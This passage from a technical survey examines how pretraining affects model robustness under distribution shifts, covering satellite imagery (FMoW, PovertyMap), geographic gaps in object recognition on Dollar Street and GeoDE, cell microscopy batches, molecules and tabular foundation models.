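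A shortage of training images doesn't fully explain the low accuracy in Africa in later years, because Oceania also has few and had the highest accuracy in both periods. Koh and colleagues suggest that Oceania's infrastructure looks more like that of the regions with plenty of data, while Africa's is more distinctive and may have changed faster. They also found that the mix of categories is very different in Africa, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. But if that difference already existed before 2013, it can't by itself explain why accuracy in Africa was so high then. A new satellite, WorldView-3, began supplying images in 2014, but the team found no sudden drop in accuracy that would point to it as the cause.

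How much pretraining could help depends on the cause. If new kinds of buildings are the problem, a network pretrained on many recent satellite images might recognize them. If the mix of categories has changed, better image features would help much less, because the model would still have learned the wrong category frequencies from its training labels.

### ImageNet pretraining left models on the same line

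The model in the table started from ImageNet weights, so ImageNet pretraining doesn't prevent the drop in Africa. It could still have made the drop smaller. Miller and colleagues tested this by comparing models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on FMoW with models trained on FMoW from scratch.

The networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than the models trained from scratch, on both the earlier and the later images. But both groups fell on the same line when accuracy on the later images was plotted against accuracy on the earlier ones. This held for both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst region.

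Pretraining therefore added no effective robustness here, unlike on camera-trap photos, but it would still produce better maps of later years.

CLIP's pretraining on web images made little difference on FMoW. Miller and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP's features, which should preserve whatever robustness the pretrained network has. The probes were above the ordinary line on CIFAR-10 but stayed close to it on FMoW. Miller and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training images contain many more of the everyday objects in CIFAR-10 than of the things an FMoW model has to recognize. Fully fine-tuned CLIP models could behave differently from these probes.

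### How to test the viewpoint explanation

Miller and colleagues conjecture that viewpoint explains why FMoW models, unlike camera-trap models, gained no robustness from ImageNet pretraining. Satellite images are always taken from above, so a network may gain little from having learned to handle new angles.

This conjecture is plausible, but Koh and colleagues point out that FMoW images do vary in viewpoint, since a satellite can photograph a place at a range of tilts. The conjecture could still hold, because the training images presumably include many of the same tilts, and a model can learn to handle them without pretraining. Viewpoint should matter only when the shift brings viewpoints that the task's own training data lack.

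One could test the viewpoint explanation directly by splitting FMoW by viewing angle instead of by year. Networks with and without ImageNet pretraining would be trained on images taken from almost straight above and tested on slanted ones. The explanation would have strong support if the pretrained networks rose above the line on this split but stayed on it for later years. It would be doubtful if they stayed on the line in both cases. FMoW's metadata already include part of the necessary information: azimuth, one of the angles that describe how a satellite took an image.

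CLIP's result has a different explanation, which needs a different experiment. If the problem is that web photos contain too little of what appears in satellite images, pretraining on satellite images would help. A team could pretrain one network on ground-level photos and an identical one on the same number of satellite images, then fine-tune both on FMoW. If only the network pretrained on satellite images rose above the line, that would show that the content of the pretraining images matters.

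### Portraits and land use over time

In FMoW, the mix of regions changes along with the years. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) isolates shifts over time in five datasets, two of which contain images. It trains models on earlier data and tests them on later data, and it measures in-distribution accuracy on held-out examples from the training years.

One of the image datasets, Yearbook, has more than 33,000 small grayscale portraits of American high school students from 1930 to 2013. A model learns to predict each student's recorded gender from photos taken before 1970, and is then tested on later photos, which span several decades of new hairstyles and clothes. The other image dataset, FMoW-Time, reuses the WILDS satellite images, but its training set includes all images up to 2015.

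| Dataset | Training years | Test years | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Worst test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 63.1 |
| FMoW-Time | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 46.0 |

The average drop on FMoW-Time is 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 in WILDS. More recent training data probably account for part of the difference, although the two in-distribution test sets also differ. Even with training data up to 2015, accuracy falls to 46.0% in the worst test period.

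Accuracy on the satellite images declines steadily as the test year moves further from the training years. The pattern is less regular on Yearbook, where models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. The number of years since training therefore poorly predicts how much accuracy a model will lose. The Yearbook results also had a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs.

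Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training. Two of them, SimCLR and SwAV, are self-supervised, meaning they learn features from images without labels. Many satellite foundation models use the same general idea. On FMoW-Time the two methods scored 44.8% and 44.9%, about nine points below ordinary training, and on Yearbook they were about one point below. These results are a reason not to assume that self-supervision makes models robust over time, but they are weak evidence about large-scale pretraining because the comparison did not vary the scale of the pretraining data.

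### Household wealth in new countries

A model that maps poverty has to work in places where nobody has measured it. Household surveys are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between nationally representative surveys. PovertyMap, the WILDS dataset for this problem, pairs satellite images of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries with a survey-based index of household assets.

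Koh and colleagues train on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 of the countries and test on about 4,000 images from four or five others. They repeat this with five different groups of test countries and average the results. They calculate the correlation between predicted and actual wealth separately for urban and rural places, and use the lower correlation as the score.

This correlation is 0.60 when the training data include the test countries and 0.45 when they don't. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, so that share falls from 36% to about 20%. The correlation falls more in rural areas, from 0.60 to 0.46, than in urban areas, where it falls from 0.65 to 0.59.

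The correlation over all places hides most of this problem. It is still 0.78 in new countries, compared with 0.83 when the training data include them. Urban places are richer than rural ones on average, so a model can get a high overall correlation largely by telling towns from countryside. In new countries, the model loses the finer distinctions that an aid agency needs to find the poorest villages.

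Some of the gap may come from how Koh and colleagues split the data. They split it at random within the training countries, so training and test images of neighboring villages can overlap, and a model can do better on familiar countries partly by remembering the area. Yeh and colleagues, who collected the original data, made sure that images in different splits did not overlap, and found a much smaller drop in new countries. Koh and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that remembering nearby places becomes a reasonable way to make predictions as labels accumulate.

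### Why photo weights fit PovertyMap poorly

Each PovertyMap image has eight channels. Seven come from a Landsat satellite and include infrared light, and the eighth records the brightness of lights at night. A network pretrained on ImageNet takes only three, for red, green and blue. A researcher must either discard the other five channels or rebuild the network's first layer to accept all eight, and ordinary photos provide no information about the additional channels.

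Discarding channels worsens predictions. When Koh and colleagues removed only the night-lights channel, the correlation in new countries fell by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 in rural areas.

The scale also differs from that of ordinary photos. Each pixel covers 30 by 30 meters, so an image spans almost seven kilometers and most houses are smaller than a pixel. Much of what a network learns from photos concerns the shapes and parts of objects, but few objects are visible in these images. Weights pretrained on photos are probably more useful for FMoW, whose original images have ordinary colors and pixels that cover less than a meter on each side.

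Even a network with ideal features could misjudge wealth in a new country if a visual cue, such as a metal roof, indicates a different level of wealth there. Healthy crops are another unreliable sign, since crop health depends on the climate and on what farmers plant. Pretraining on unlabeled images can't correct such errors, because the images come with no information about wealth. Training on labels from the new countries can correct them, which is consistent with the recovery from 0.45 to 0.60 when the team sampled its training data from all 23 countries.

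It is unclear how much of the drop comes from visual cues changing meaning and how much from unfamiliar landscapes. Koh and colleagues suggest that the roof signal may reverse, but they did not measure this. Their PovertyMap experiments show that the shift is serious, but they compare training algorithms rather than models with and without pretraining, so they don't show how much pretraining would reduce the drop.

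### Foundation models trained on satellite images

Several groups have tried to solve the mismatch by pretraining models on satellite images, often including the infrared channels. Most of these *Earth-observation foundation models* learn without labels. A common method is to hide parts of an image and train the network to reconstruct them.

Many of these models were trained on far less data than the largest models pretrained on web images. *PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024) lists 1 terabyte of pretraining data for Prithvi and 30 terabytes for Satlas. LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion web images, takes up more than 200 terabytes.

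Marsocci and colleagues tested a range of such foundation models on 11 datasets, with tasks including mapping crops, floods and damaged buildings, and compared them with ordinary networks trained only on each task's own data. With all the labels, one ordinary network, a U-Net, outperformed most of the foundation models. With only 10% of the labels, some foundation models, such as CROMA, did better than the ordinary networks, but on average the foundation models had no clear advantage. Pretraining helped most when its images resembled the task's images in resolution and channels.

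A year later, in *GEO-Bench-2*, Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 pretrained models on 19 datasets. The table shows the ranks of seven of the models, where 1 is best.

| Model | Pretraining images | Core datasets | Pixels under 10 m | Multispectral tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | Earth observation | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | ImageNet | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-Large | web photos | 3 | 2 | 4 |
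| Prithvi-EO-2.0 (600M) | Earth observation | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| TerraMind Large | Earth observation | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | satellite | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 14 | 12 | 14 |

ImageNet weights do surprisingly well against Earth-observation models. A large ImageNet network came second on the core datasets, a balanced selection from the whole benchmark, behind only one Earth-observation model. Earth-observation models took the top three places on multispectral tasks, which need more than the visible colors. This fits the explanation for why ImageNet weights suit PovertyMap poorly.

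ResNet-50 also had ImageNet weights but came last, which shows how much the network itself matters. The ranking includes no models trained from scratch, so it can't show how much pretraining helped any of the ranked models. Several members of the team work at IBM, NASA and the European Space Agency, which helped develop Prithvi or TerraMind, so the comparison isn't fully independent. But neither model came first on the core datasets.

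Pretraining on web-scale photos can also produce very good features for satellite tasks that use ordinary color images. *DINOv3* (2025) compares two versions of its largest model on six classification tasks from the original GEO-Bench. The version pretrained on web photos averaged 81.6, compared with 81.1 for the version pretrained on satellite images, and scored higher on five of the six tasks. According to the paper, both beat earlier Earth-observation models that used six or more channels. These are the developers' own results, but they match Simumba and colleagues' finding that photo pretraining is competitive when the images are sharp and in color.

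None of these rankings measures how much performance a model loses in a new region or a later year, as FMoW and PovertyMap do. A model can rank first for accuracy and still lose as much as the others under these shifts. Simumba and colleagues aimed for geographically balanced splits, and none of their nine groups of tasks isolates a change of region or year. Marsocci and colleagues describe how well such models handle new regions, sensors and times as "largely unexplored". *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) disputes even the ordinary rankings.

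A good test would need networks that differ only in their pretraining. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) includes suitable controls, with one ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, another pretrained on Sentinel-2 satellite images, and a version of DINOv3 with no pretraining. Its subject is wrong labels, but a team could fine-tune the same networks on FMoW's earlier years and see which end up above the line in later years.

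Such a team would have to decide which years of satellite images to include in pretraining. If the archive ran past 2016, the network would train on images from the test years, and the test would no longer measure performance on an unseen future. Including those years may still help someone mapping land use today, since recent unlabeled images are much easier to get than recent labels. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, extra data raise a classifier above the line only if they contain information about the shift, and recent satellite images of Africa are far more likely to contain it than photos from the web.

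## Do larger models recognize everyday objects equally well in every country?

Models recognize everyday objects such as stoves, sofas and toothbrushes more accurately in European homes than in African ones, even though web-scale pretraining should work best on such objects because they are common in web photos. Larger models have raised accuracy in both, but the gap has narrowed slowly or not at all.

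*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six recognition systems on photos of household items and found large differences in accuracy by income and country. Some items, such as dish soap, looked different from place to place. Others appeared in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

The difference between countries is closer to a subpopulation shift than to domain generalization, because a large web dataset probably contains some photos from nearly every country, but many more from North America and Western Europe.

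### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Most of this research relies on two photo collections. One of them, Dollar Street, has 38,479 photos of household items and activities from homes in 63 countries, taken by professional and volunteer photographers. Each photo is labeled with the household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671 after adjustment for local prices. These figures are based on households' self-reported consumption and income, according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023). Coverage is uneven, with 45 photos from Canada and 4,704 from India, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025).

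For the other collection, *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people for 61,940 new photos of 40 kinds of object, from stoves to storefronts. The photos come in roughly equal numbers from Africa, the Americas, Europe, East Asia, Southeast Asia and West Asia. The researchers asked for photos of a single well-lit, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the picture.

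A standard ImageNet classifier can only output one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so researchers have to match each object to a class. Some matches are exact, such as "radio", but others are loose. In one widely used list for Dollar Street, the classifier is marked correct only if it predicts "medicine cabinet" for medication, "washing machine" for washing clothes, and "tile roof" for a roof. CLIP avoids this problem when used zero-shot because it can use the collection's own labels.

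### More accurate models, wider gaps

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 100 models from 16 architectures on both collections. The models ranged from small ImageNet networks to CLIP models pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

The team plotted every model's accuracy on a test set against its ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the *progress rate*.

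| Test set | Progress rate | Compared with Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 1.50 | 2.8 |

A model that was one point better on ImageNet was typically about half a point better on Dollar Street, but more than a point better on the ImageNet variants. Richards and colleagues summarize this as up to 2.5 times more progress on the standard benchmarks than on geographic shifts, and report a similar shortfall on GeoDE.

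Their other measure, *disparity*, is the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions:

disparity = max |P_i − P_j|,

where P_i is the accuracy in region i. In practice this was usually Europe's accuracy minus Africa's. CLIP models still differed by 7 to 20 points between regions. The best one had a disparity of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE, compared with averages of 14.5 and 5.0 for ResNets.

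On Dollar Street, the disparity more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. An invented example shows how this can happen while every region benefits. Suppose that a new model scores 80% on ImageNet and an old one 50%:

| Region (invented) | Old model | New model | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 30 | 60 | 1.0 |
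| Americas | 28 | 55 | 0.9 |
| Asia | 26 | 53 | 0.9 |
| Africa | 24 | 42 | 0.6 |
| Average | 27 | 52.5 | 0.85 |
| Disparity | 6 | 18 | |

The disparity triples, but someone in Africa would still want the new model, which is 18 points more accurate there.

The tripling also depends on the starting point, since very weak models are wrong nearly everywhere and so show little disparity. ResNets already had an average disparity of 14.5 points, so much of the tripling must have happened among models weaker than a typical ResNet. The best CLIP model's disparity was only 2.5 points larger than the ResNet average. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in all regions, and better ImageNet scores did not predict a larger or smaller disparity.

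Richards and colleagues also compared models by parameter count and amount of training data. Disparities were slightly larger on average for models with more of either, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend. There is therefore good evidence that scale had not closed the gap by 2023, but only weak evidence that it had widened the gap.

### Labels, photo quality and income

Loose label matches probably contribute to these results. For example, matching "washing clothes" to "washing machine" favors households that own one. Loose matches could also lower the progress rate, since the slope would be half as steep if models could get credit on only half of the photos. But CLIP used Dollar Street's own labels and still had a large disparity, so loose matches can't be the whole explanation.

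Dollar Street's labels may also be a problem. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) had annotators review about 14,000 of the photos, and the annotators disputed 18.1% of the labels. The team then showed the disputed photos to people from several countries. People from the region where a photo was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere. Regional differences in what a word means therefore seem to matter little.

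This doesn't rule out labels that look wrong to everyone. Among the disputed photos, annotators rejected 88.4% of the "toilet paper" labels and 79.3% of the "toothbrushes" labels. If such labels are more common in poor homes, where people may use something else for the same purpose, even a perfect model would show a gap. If 20% of labels were unusable in Africa and 5% in Europe, for example, it would score 80% and 95%. The measured gap would then widen as models improved.

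Image resolution explains very little, since Gustafson and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy was below 0.05. The number of ImageNet photos per class was also only weakly related to accuracy. But other aspects of photo quality may matter, since dark lighting and partly hidden objects were especially common among CLIP's mistakes on photos from low-income homes.

Unusual texture was the factor most strongly linked to those mistakes. Annotators noted it in 10.2% of low-income photos and 2.0% of high-income ones. A ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture scored 29.3% on the low-income photos with unusual texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary one. However, Richards and colleagues found that a texture-debiased ResNet-50 had a slightly larger regional disparity on Dollar Street as a whole (16.2 points against 15.2).

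GeoDE's photo instructions remove many of these difficulties, and the gap between regions is smaller there but remains. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, a CLIP model scored 85.8% on European photos and 78.7% on African ones. It recognized 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy varied more between regions than chance would explain. *DIG In* (2023), a study of image generators, notes that Dollar Street focuses on low-income, remote homes and sets no minimum size for the object. Both could help explain why the gaps on Dollar Street are larger.

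Household income may account for most of the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street. In Gustafson and colleagues' counts, about 55% of the African photos come from low-income homes, compared with none of the European ones. The largest *DINOv3* model scores 69.6% on low-income homes, 85.7% on medium-income homes and 90.9% on high-income homes. If accuracy depended only on income, each region's mix of homes would give about 77% in Africa and 88% in Europe, a gap of roughly 11 points compared with the actual 14.0. This estimate is rough, partly because over half of the low-income photos are African, so the income averages already include some effect of region.

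When accuracy nears 100%, the best region has little room to improve, and the others can catch up. This ceiling effect ordinarily narrows gaps, so it can't explain a widening one unless faulty labels limit measured accuracy more in poor homes. It is also a reason to be cautious about small gaps on GeoDE, where recent models average about 95%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Richards and colleagues also tested whether a pretrained model already had the features it needed. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, and retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street's training photos. They then tested it on other Dollar Street photos and on 20 GeoDE classes.

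| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street disparity | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.5 | 17.1 | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| After | 76.8 | 5.5 | 77.0 | 1.6 |

The disparity fell by about two thirds on both collections, so the network's features could support much more even performance than the original last layer produced.

Some of the improvement on Dollar Street surely came from learning its labels. A model can stop labeling a box of pills "medicine cabinet" without learning anything about other countries. The retrained model had also trained on labeled photos from every region, so Dollar Street no longer tested it under the original shift. GeoDE provides better evidence, because its photos came from a separate project and the model did not train on them.

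A useful control would be to retrain the last layer on the same number of photos from wealthy European homes. If the disparity on GeoDE fell by as much, the benefit would come from better label matches rather than geographic variety. In the other direction, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding GeoDE photos to ImageNet training data raised accuracy on Dollar Street by 9.0 points.

### What English-only filtering costs

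Developers of web-scale models often keep only images with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filtering by training versions of SigLIP, a model of the same type as CLIP. One version used only English captions. Another used captions from all over the world, with the non-English ones machine-translated into English. The models were otherwise identical, and each trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, so they differed in the composition of their data but not its amount.

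| Zero-shot result | English only | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Dollar Street accuracy | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE accuracy | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Accuracy on landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street gap, richest to poorest homes | 32.5 | 27.4 |

The English-only model recognized 62.4% of objects in the richest group of homes and 29.9% in the poorest. Training on global data narrowed this gap by about five points. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have chosen the English-only data, which made the model less accurate on photos from most of the world.

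The average gain on Dollar Street was only 1.4 points, because accuracy fell on photos from North America and Europe while it rose on those from Africa and South America. The gap between regions therefore narrowed partly because accuracy fell where it had been highest.

Training order also matters. Models that started on global data and finished on English data could match the English-only model on ImageNet and still recognize more landmarks. Starting with English data and finishing with global data gave a worse trade-off. The difference between the global and English-only models was even larger in their image features alone. With 25 example photos per country, a linear probe identified the country of a GeoDE photo 36.5% of the time using the global model's features, compared with 23.2% using the English-only model's.

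These results fit Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, since a billion more images with English captions may include few photos of the stoves and roofs that the image model gets wrong.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes models trained on a mixture of English and multilingual data, partly because of Pouget and colleagues' recommendations. They were usually more accurate on Dollar Street than first-generation SigLIP models of the same size and resolution, but the gap between income groups shrank by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The gap was 33.3 points for the smallest SigLIP 2 model and about 28 for the largest, so greater size may help a little. The paper reports very minor or no benefits when results are broken down by income on Dollar Street and by region on GeoDE.

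The DINO models have made more progress. *DINOv3* compares its largest model with DINOv2 and with SEERv2, an earlier model that Meta trained on geographically diverse images. It evaluates all three with a protocol from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which scores models differently from the SigLIP tests, so the results aren't directly comparable with SigLIP's.

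| Model | Africa | Europe | Gap | Low income | High income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 |
| DINOv2 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 |
| DINOv3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 |

Here accuracy rose faster in Africa than in Europe, the opposite of what Richards and colleagues found across older models. Size alone doesn't explain this, since SEERv2 has 10 billion parameters and DINOv3 has 7 billion. Richards and colleagues also found that a DINOv2 model with only 86 million parameters had the lowest GeoDE disparity of all the models they tested, at 2.5 points. They attributed this to careful selection of its training data, though they did not test that explanation separately.

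Between SEERv2 and DINOv3, the gap between African and European photos on Dollar Street fell from 19.7 to 14.0 percentage points, but it did not narrow in relative terms. SEERv2 made 2.4 times as many errors on African photos as on European ones, and DINOv3 makes 2.5 times as many.

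## How much does pretraining help on data unlike ordinary web images?

Stoves and toothbrushes are common in web photos, even if few of the photos come from poorer homes. Retina scans, stained cells, molecules and hospital records are much rarer on the web or aren't photos at all. There is also less evidence on such data. Many studies measure how accurate pretrained models are, but few compare them with models trained from scratch under a distribution shift.

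### Better ImageNet models on six practical tasks

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on other image tasks after fine-tuning. They took 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and fine-tuned each on six datasets collected for a practical purpose rather than scraped from the web. They tuned the training settings extensively.

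The table shows three of the networks, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. AlexNet (2012) has an ImageNet accuracy of 56.5%, VGG-16 (2014) has 73.4%, and EfficientNet B4 (2019) has 83.4%. The slope is the average gain on the task for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, among networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%.

| Dataset and task | Metric | AlexNet | VGG-16 | EfficientNet B4 | Slope |
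|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps: animal species | accuracy | 63.6 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
| APTOS: diabetic eye disease in retina photos | agreement with clinicians | 88.4 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas: proteins in microscope images | macro F1 | 38.5 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| SIIM-ISIC: melanoma in photos of skin | AUC | 92.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
| Cassava: leaf diseases | accuracy | 82.6 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
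| EuroSAT: land use from satellite | accuracy | 97.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

VGG-16 beat AlexNet on all six datasets, but further progress on ImageNet made little difference on four of them. EfficientNet B4 is ten points more accurate than VGG-16 on ImageNet but did worse on four of the six datasets.

The exceptions are the camera-trap photos and the protein images. The camera-trap result is easy to explain, since ImageNet contains many animals. The protein result is more surprising because, by a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the protein images are the farthest from ImageNet of the six datasets. EuroSAT, with a slope of zero, is the closest. So visual similarity to ImageNet is a poor guide to where a better ImageNet model will help. Even on the protein images, ten more points on ImageNet correspond to only about three more points of macro F1, and individual networks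 vary widely around that trend.

A flat slope could also mean that a task has no room for improvement. That is probably true of EuroSAT, where most networks exceed 99%, but not of the retina photos. They come from a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The competition's hidden test photos were harder than Fang and colleagues' test set. The winning entry scored 0.936 on the hidden photos, where 1 means perfect agreement with the clinicians. A ResNet-50 scored 0.867 with light data augmentation (small random changes to the training images) and 0.900 with stronger changes to color and geometry. In runs that also used extra training photos, the much deeper ResNet-152 did no better than the ResNet-50.

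On the camera-trap photos, stronger augmentation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 72.0% to 73.6% but made little difference to two small vision transformers.

Fang and colleagues then replaced the ImageNet networks with CLIP models. With a ResNet-50, CLIP pretraining scored higher than ImageNet pretraining on three datasets and lower on the other three. With a mid-sized vision transformer, it scored higher on four, including by 5.7 points on camera traps. The largest CLIP model, which also uses larger images, scored higher than every ImageNet network on all six datasets. Its lead over the best of them was 4.7 points on camera traps but only about a quarter of a point on cassava leaves and EuroSAT. Web-scale pretraining can therefore help on data that did not come from the web, though this model's size and image resolution probably account for some of its lead.

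These experiments all test transfer, which is how well a pretrained network adapts to a new task, rather than OOD robustness. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned on labeled examples of each task and measured accuracy mostly on further examples from the same source. The camera-trap dataset includes photos from new locations, but they used only photos from the training locations. Every network in the comparison was pretrained, so the flat slopes don't show how a network trained from scratch would have done.

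The results still bear indirectly on robustness. Where out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, a network that is more accurate on ImageNet but no more accurate on a task's ID data should not improve on its OOD data either, unless its OOD accuracy also rises above the linear trend.

Fang and colleagues suggest that test sets scraped from the web might be a special case because they sample the same data that a web-scale model learns from. A large enough model can therefore do well on them without being good at anything else. Even training on the entire web wouldn't guarantee that a model does well on retina photos from a rural clinic. Fang and colleagues also found that a network's average score on the other five practical datasets predicted its score on the retina photos much better than its ImageNet accuracy did. Some networks seem better suited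 to practical tasks in general, and ImageNet accuracy doesn't identify them well.

### Cells in new experimental batches

Biologists who search for new drugs often treat cells in many ways, photograph them through a microscope and look for changes. Even when a single laboratory tries to keep everything constant, the temperature, humidity or concentration of a chemical may differ slightly between batches of experiments, so cells given the same treatment can look different. These batch effects are like those in pathology slides from different hospitals.

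*RxRx1* (2023) describes a dataset built to study differences between experimental batches. It has 125,510 images of four types of human cells from 51 batches. The cells received one of 1,108 treatments, each of which mainly suppresses one gene, and a model must identify the treatment from an image. Random guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. In the WILDS version, the training set covers 33 batches and the test set 14 others. The baseline model was pretrained on ImageNet, but its accuracy still fell from 39.8% to 29.9% on new batches.

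Batch effects are hard to remove because many of them act through the same biology as the treatments. For example, a richer growth medium can make cells multiply faster, and so can a treatment that changes the activity of certain genes. If a method makes a model ignore signs of faster growth, the model may also miss the treatment effect it is supposed to detect.

In an earlier Kaggle competition, the best entrants reached nearly perfect accuracy on the same test batches, so the low scores do not mean that the images lack the necessary information. The entrants had larger images with all six color channels instead of three, used bigger networks, and could combine two images of each sample. They also had labels for some control samples in the test batches, and some used the fact that the same groups of treatments always shared a plate. That last trick does not show whether a model can recognize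 cells in a new batch, but the other differences suggest that accuracy far above 29.9% is possible on this shift.

*MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) compares different kinds of pretraining, which the WILDS experiments don't do. It uses images from Cell Painting, a widely used procedure that stains cells with six fluorescent dyes, and tests pretrained networks without fine-tuning them. One test takes an image of cells treated with a drug and checks whether the most similar images show cells treated with other drugs that work in the same way. Harder versions exclude images from the same batch, and then all images from the same institution.

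DINOv2, which was pretrained on ordinary photos, generally did best on this test. It beat an ImageNet network and models pretrained on microscope images, so specialist pretraining gave no advantage here. But every model, including DINOv2, did worst when the matches had to come from another institution. The share of drugs with statistically significant matches then fell below 5%, which is about what chance would produce.

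Besides drug mechanisms, the benchmark's tasks included matching genes with similar functions and matching repeats of the same treatment. Hayir and colleagues conclude that no pretrained model beats classic image analysis in all settings, and that the classic methods remain the best general choice. These methods, used in programs such as CellProfiler, compute hand-designed measurements and involve no pretraining.

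Photo pretraining gives a network useful features for microscopy when there is no shift. In *μ-Bench* (2024), a linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached an average accuracy of 86% across a range of microscopy tasks. Comparing cells across laboratories is harder. *MorphoCLIP* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains for this directly by teaching a network to give similar features to cells with the same treatment in different wells and plates. According to the paper, this improved the matching of related genes.

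### Molecules with unfamiliar structures

Pretraining on photos cannot help with OGB-MolPCBA, the WILDS dataset of molecules, because the inputs are graphs with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. The task is to predict the results of 128 laboratory tests, such as whether a molecule binds to a particular enzyme. Chemists can make far more molecules than they can test, and the most interesting candidates are often unlike those already tested.

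The dataset groups more than 400,000 molecules by *scaffold*, the structure that related molecules share. The training set contains the 44,930 largest groups, which average 7.8 molecules each. The test set contains 43,793 molecules, each with its own scaffold. The baseline loses 7.2 points of average precision on new scaffolds. This figure may understate the loss, because the in-distribution score comes from a random split that also puts many molecules with unique scaffolds in the test set.

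The share of positive results is about the same in the training and test sets, so the shift seems to be mainly in the molecules' structure. A model pretrained on a wider range of molecules might perform better, but the WILDS baselines don't include one.

### Tables on credit, lead and voting

Banks and health agencies keep much of their data in tables of facts about people, such as age and income. TableShift (Gardner and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of distribution shifts in such data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained models on three TableShift datasets.

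Tabular foundation models don't need fine-tuning. A user gives the model the labeled training rows and new unlabeled rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. It learned to do this by training on many other tables. Some models trained on real tables and others on synthetic ones, which a program generates from made-up rules of cause and effect.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | What changes | Training rows | ID test rows | OOD test rows |
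|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | whether a borrower repays a home equity credit line | share of borrowers who repay | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
| Childhood Lead | whether a child has high blood lead | household poverty | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Voting | whether a US adult votes | from other regions to the South | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

Models of every kind scored worse on the shifted data, with AUC falling by 0.003 to 0.060. The drop was largest on Childhood Lead and smallest on Voting. The models that Loza and colleagues class as pretrained on real data scored highest on both familiar and shifted data. But their AUC fell by an average of 0.019, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic tables and 0.015 for Mitra, which used a mixture of two kinds of generator. Loza and colleagues also report that models with higher scores on familiar data tended to score higher on shifted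 data, as Gardner and colleagues had found for traditional models.

The study is too small to rank the kinds of pretraining. Two of the nine models were too demanding to run on Voting, so the averages don't all cover the same datasets, and Mitra is the only model in its group. The grouping is also doubtful, because the paper lists TabFM under real-world pretraining but elsewhere describes it as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. The ID test on HELOC has only 278 rows. By a standard formula, an AUC of about 0.72 on so few rows has a standard error of at least 0.03, which is larger than any of the average losses the study compares.

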